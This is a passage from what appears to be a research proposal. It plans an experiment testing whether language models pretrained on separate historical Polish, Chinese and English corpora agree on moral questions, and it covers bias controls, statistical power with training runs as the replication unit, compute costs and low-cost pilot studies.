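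Agreement on every type of question would be the most striking result, but it would not show whether the models had relied on moral evidence or inherited bias, because all three literatures could share a bias, such as the view that servants should obey their masters. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the facts-by-verdicts ablation in each corpus.

If agreement survives only on a core of moral questions, researchers should compare the remaining moral questions with factual ones of similar length and difficulty. Suppose models trained on different corpora agree about which of two brothers inherits the farm in a complicated story, but disagree about whether he should share it. Their moral disagreement is then unlikely to come from failing to follow the story.

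All the models read the same reports for facts, so the tone of those reports could sway every model in the same direction. Rewriting the reports in a cold or hostile tone, with the same facts, would help test for this.

Shared post-training is the easiest case to investigate further. Researchers could train the models with a third recipe that teaches the opposite verdicts on some of the same subjects. If the models agree just as strongly on the reversed verdicts, the recipe can impose agreement. If the reversed recipe works much less well, the ordinary one probably relied on something the models had already learned. Both recipes should leave out some types of moral question, because Liu, Xu and colleagues found that training on one set of survey questions also shifted answers to others, though less strongly.

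After a collapse in agreement, researchers could train more models on all three corpora together, with different seeds. If those models agree with one another and give sound factual reasons, each corpus alone may have lacked part of the evidence.

### Why models are the limiting sample

Asking more questions does not make up for having few models. If one Polish model's judgments are unusually harsh because of its random seed, they will be harsh across hundreds of questions, and asking thousands more would only measure that model's harshness more precisely.

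For this reason, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats the training run as the unit of replication and counts later tests of the same run as repeated measurements. By that standard, the 18 assistants provide only nine independent pretraining runs, because each base model appears twice.

The effect on precision can be estimated. Let *R* be the number of pretraining runs and *Q* the number of questions. Suppose the researchers measure how far agreement drops, in percentage points, when two models come from different corpora. Roughly, the standard error of the average drop is

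√(*s*²/*R* + *u*²/*Q* + *v*²/(*RQ*))

where *s* is how much the drop varies between runs, *u* is how much it varies between questions, and *v* is the remaining variation. With invented values of 10, 30 and 50 points, nine runs and 400 questions give

√(100/9 + 900/400 + 2,500/3,600) ≈ 3.7 points

An experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a drop 2.8 times as large as its standard error, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the smallest such difference the minimum detectable effect and uses it to plan how many questions to ask. In this example, it would be:

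| Pretraining runs | 100 questions | 400 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 13.4 points | 10.5 points | 9.6 points |
| 18 | 11.2 points | 8.0 points | 6.9 points |
| 36 | 9.9 points | 6.4 points | 5.1 points |

With nine runs, the figure stays at or above 9.3 points however many questions are used. Doubling the runs while keeping 400 questions lowers it more than using five times as many questions.

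We can compare these figures with the invented survival ratios. If the models condemn half the cases, a fall in kappa from 0.70 to 0.35 means that agreement falls from 85% to 67.5%, or 17.5 points. Nine runs should be enough to detect that. But agreement about basic facts also falls, by 9 points, so to show that moral agreement falls further, the experiment must detect a difference of 8.5 points. That would probably take about 18 runs and 400 questions. Comparing types of moral question would take about 400 questions of each type.

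Under the plain recipe, 36 pairs answering 400 questions produce 14,400 comparisons. Wrongly treating these as independent would give a standard error of about 1 point instead of 3.7, making the experiment look much more precise than it is. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that such errors can understate uncertainty by a factor of three or more, and recommends a statistical model that allows for variation between questions and between sessions.

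The simple formula is somewhat optimistic, because each run appears in many pairs and runs on the same corpus share that corpus's peculiarities. It is better to simulate the whole experiment many times with made-up answers before training anything. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) plans its comparison of languages this way.

For conclusions about human writing in general, the sample is even smaller, because there are only three corpora. Extra seeds measure the differences among these three more precisely but give no information about other corpora. Nine corpora with two seeds each are therefore a better use of 18 runs than three corpora with six seeds each. Two seeds is probably the minimum. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) points out that its own analysis had no direct measure of run-to-run noise with a single seed, and that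 even two seeds could not show whether the noise was equally large in every condition.

### What the experiment would cost

Liu trained a Chinese model with 983 million parameters in 21 hours on one H100 chip. Nine such runs would take 189 hours, or about eight days. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, the pretraining would cost less than $600.

The computing needed for pretraining grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. Scaling up Liu's figure gives these estimates for larger versions:

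| Size of each model | Tokens processed | Hours per run | Hours for nine runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lüshi-1840 (983 million parameters) | 5.9 billion | 21 | 189 |
| TypewriterLM (7.24 billion) | 140 billion | about 3,700 | about 33,000 |
| talkie (13 billion) | 260 billion | about 12,200 | about 110,000 |

At the same price, the largest version would cost about $330,000. The actual cost would probably be higher, since large models usually need many chips, which spend some of their time exchanging data.

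The shortage of text is a greater obstacle than the price. The Polish and Chinese corpora are far smaller than the English one. Liu's model was already trained on almost five passes over its corpus, while TypewriterLM was trained on about 2.6 passes over its much larger one. Most of the extra historical English that Levine and colleagues hope to collect would not help here, because the English models must not be trained on far more text than the Chinese ones.

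Modern Polish, Chinese and English web text would support much larger models than the historical text, but with more translation and borrowing between the corpora. It may be best to run both versions. If, in each version, models trained on different corpora agreed about cruelty and disagreed about obedience, neither weak models nor recent borrowing would easily explain the pattern.

People would still have to write 800 questions, check that they mean the same thing in three languages, prepare the recipes and remove misdated books. For the smallest version, this work would almost certainly cost more than the computing.

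### What researchers could run now

Several parts of the experiment need no new pretraining. The talkie-lm collection includes talkie's base model and its modern twin, so researchers could ask both all the English questions and see whether the moral answers change more like the answers about facts or the answers about conventions. With only one run of each model, they could not calculate a survival ratio.

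Fehlauer and colleagues used a public set of small English models with ten runs at each size. Testing these models could show how much moral answers vary between seeds and how large a model must be before its answers become stable. This would replace the invented value of *s* with a measured one, although the largest model in that study had only 410 million parameters.

Researchers could also use the five monolingual models of about a billion parameters that Zhou and colleagues compared. Training one copy of each model with the plain recipe and another with the shared recipe would produce ten assistants. Comparing them would be a first test of whether shared post-training makes separately trained models agree, and it would take little compute.

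Before training the full set, researchers could run a pilot with models the size of Liu's smaller ones, which have 294 million parameters. Each of those took about four hours to train, so nine would take a day and a half on one chip. If models trained on the same corpus didn't all rate drowning kittens for fun as worse than drowning rats in a granary, the researchers would need larger models or simpler questions.
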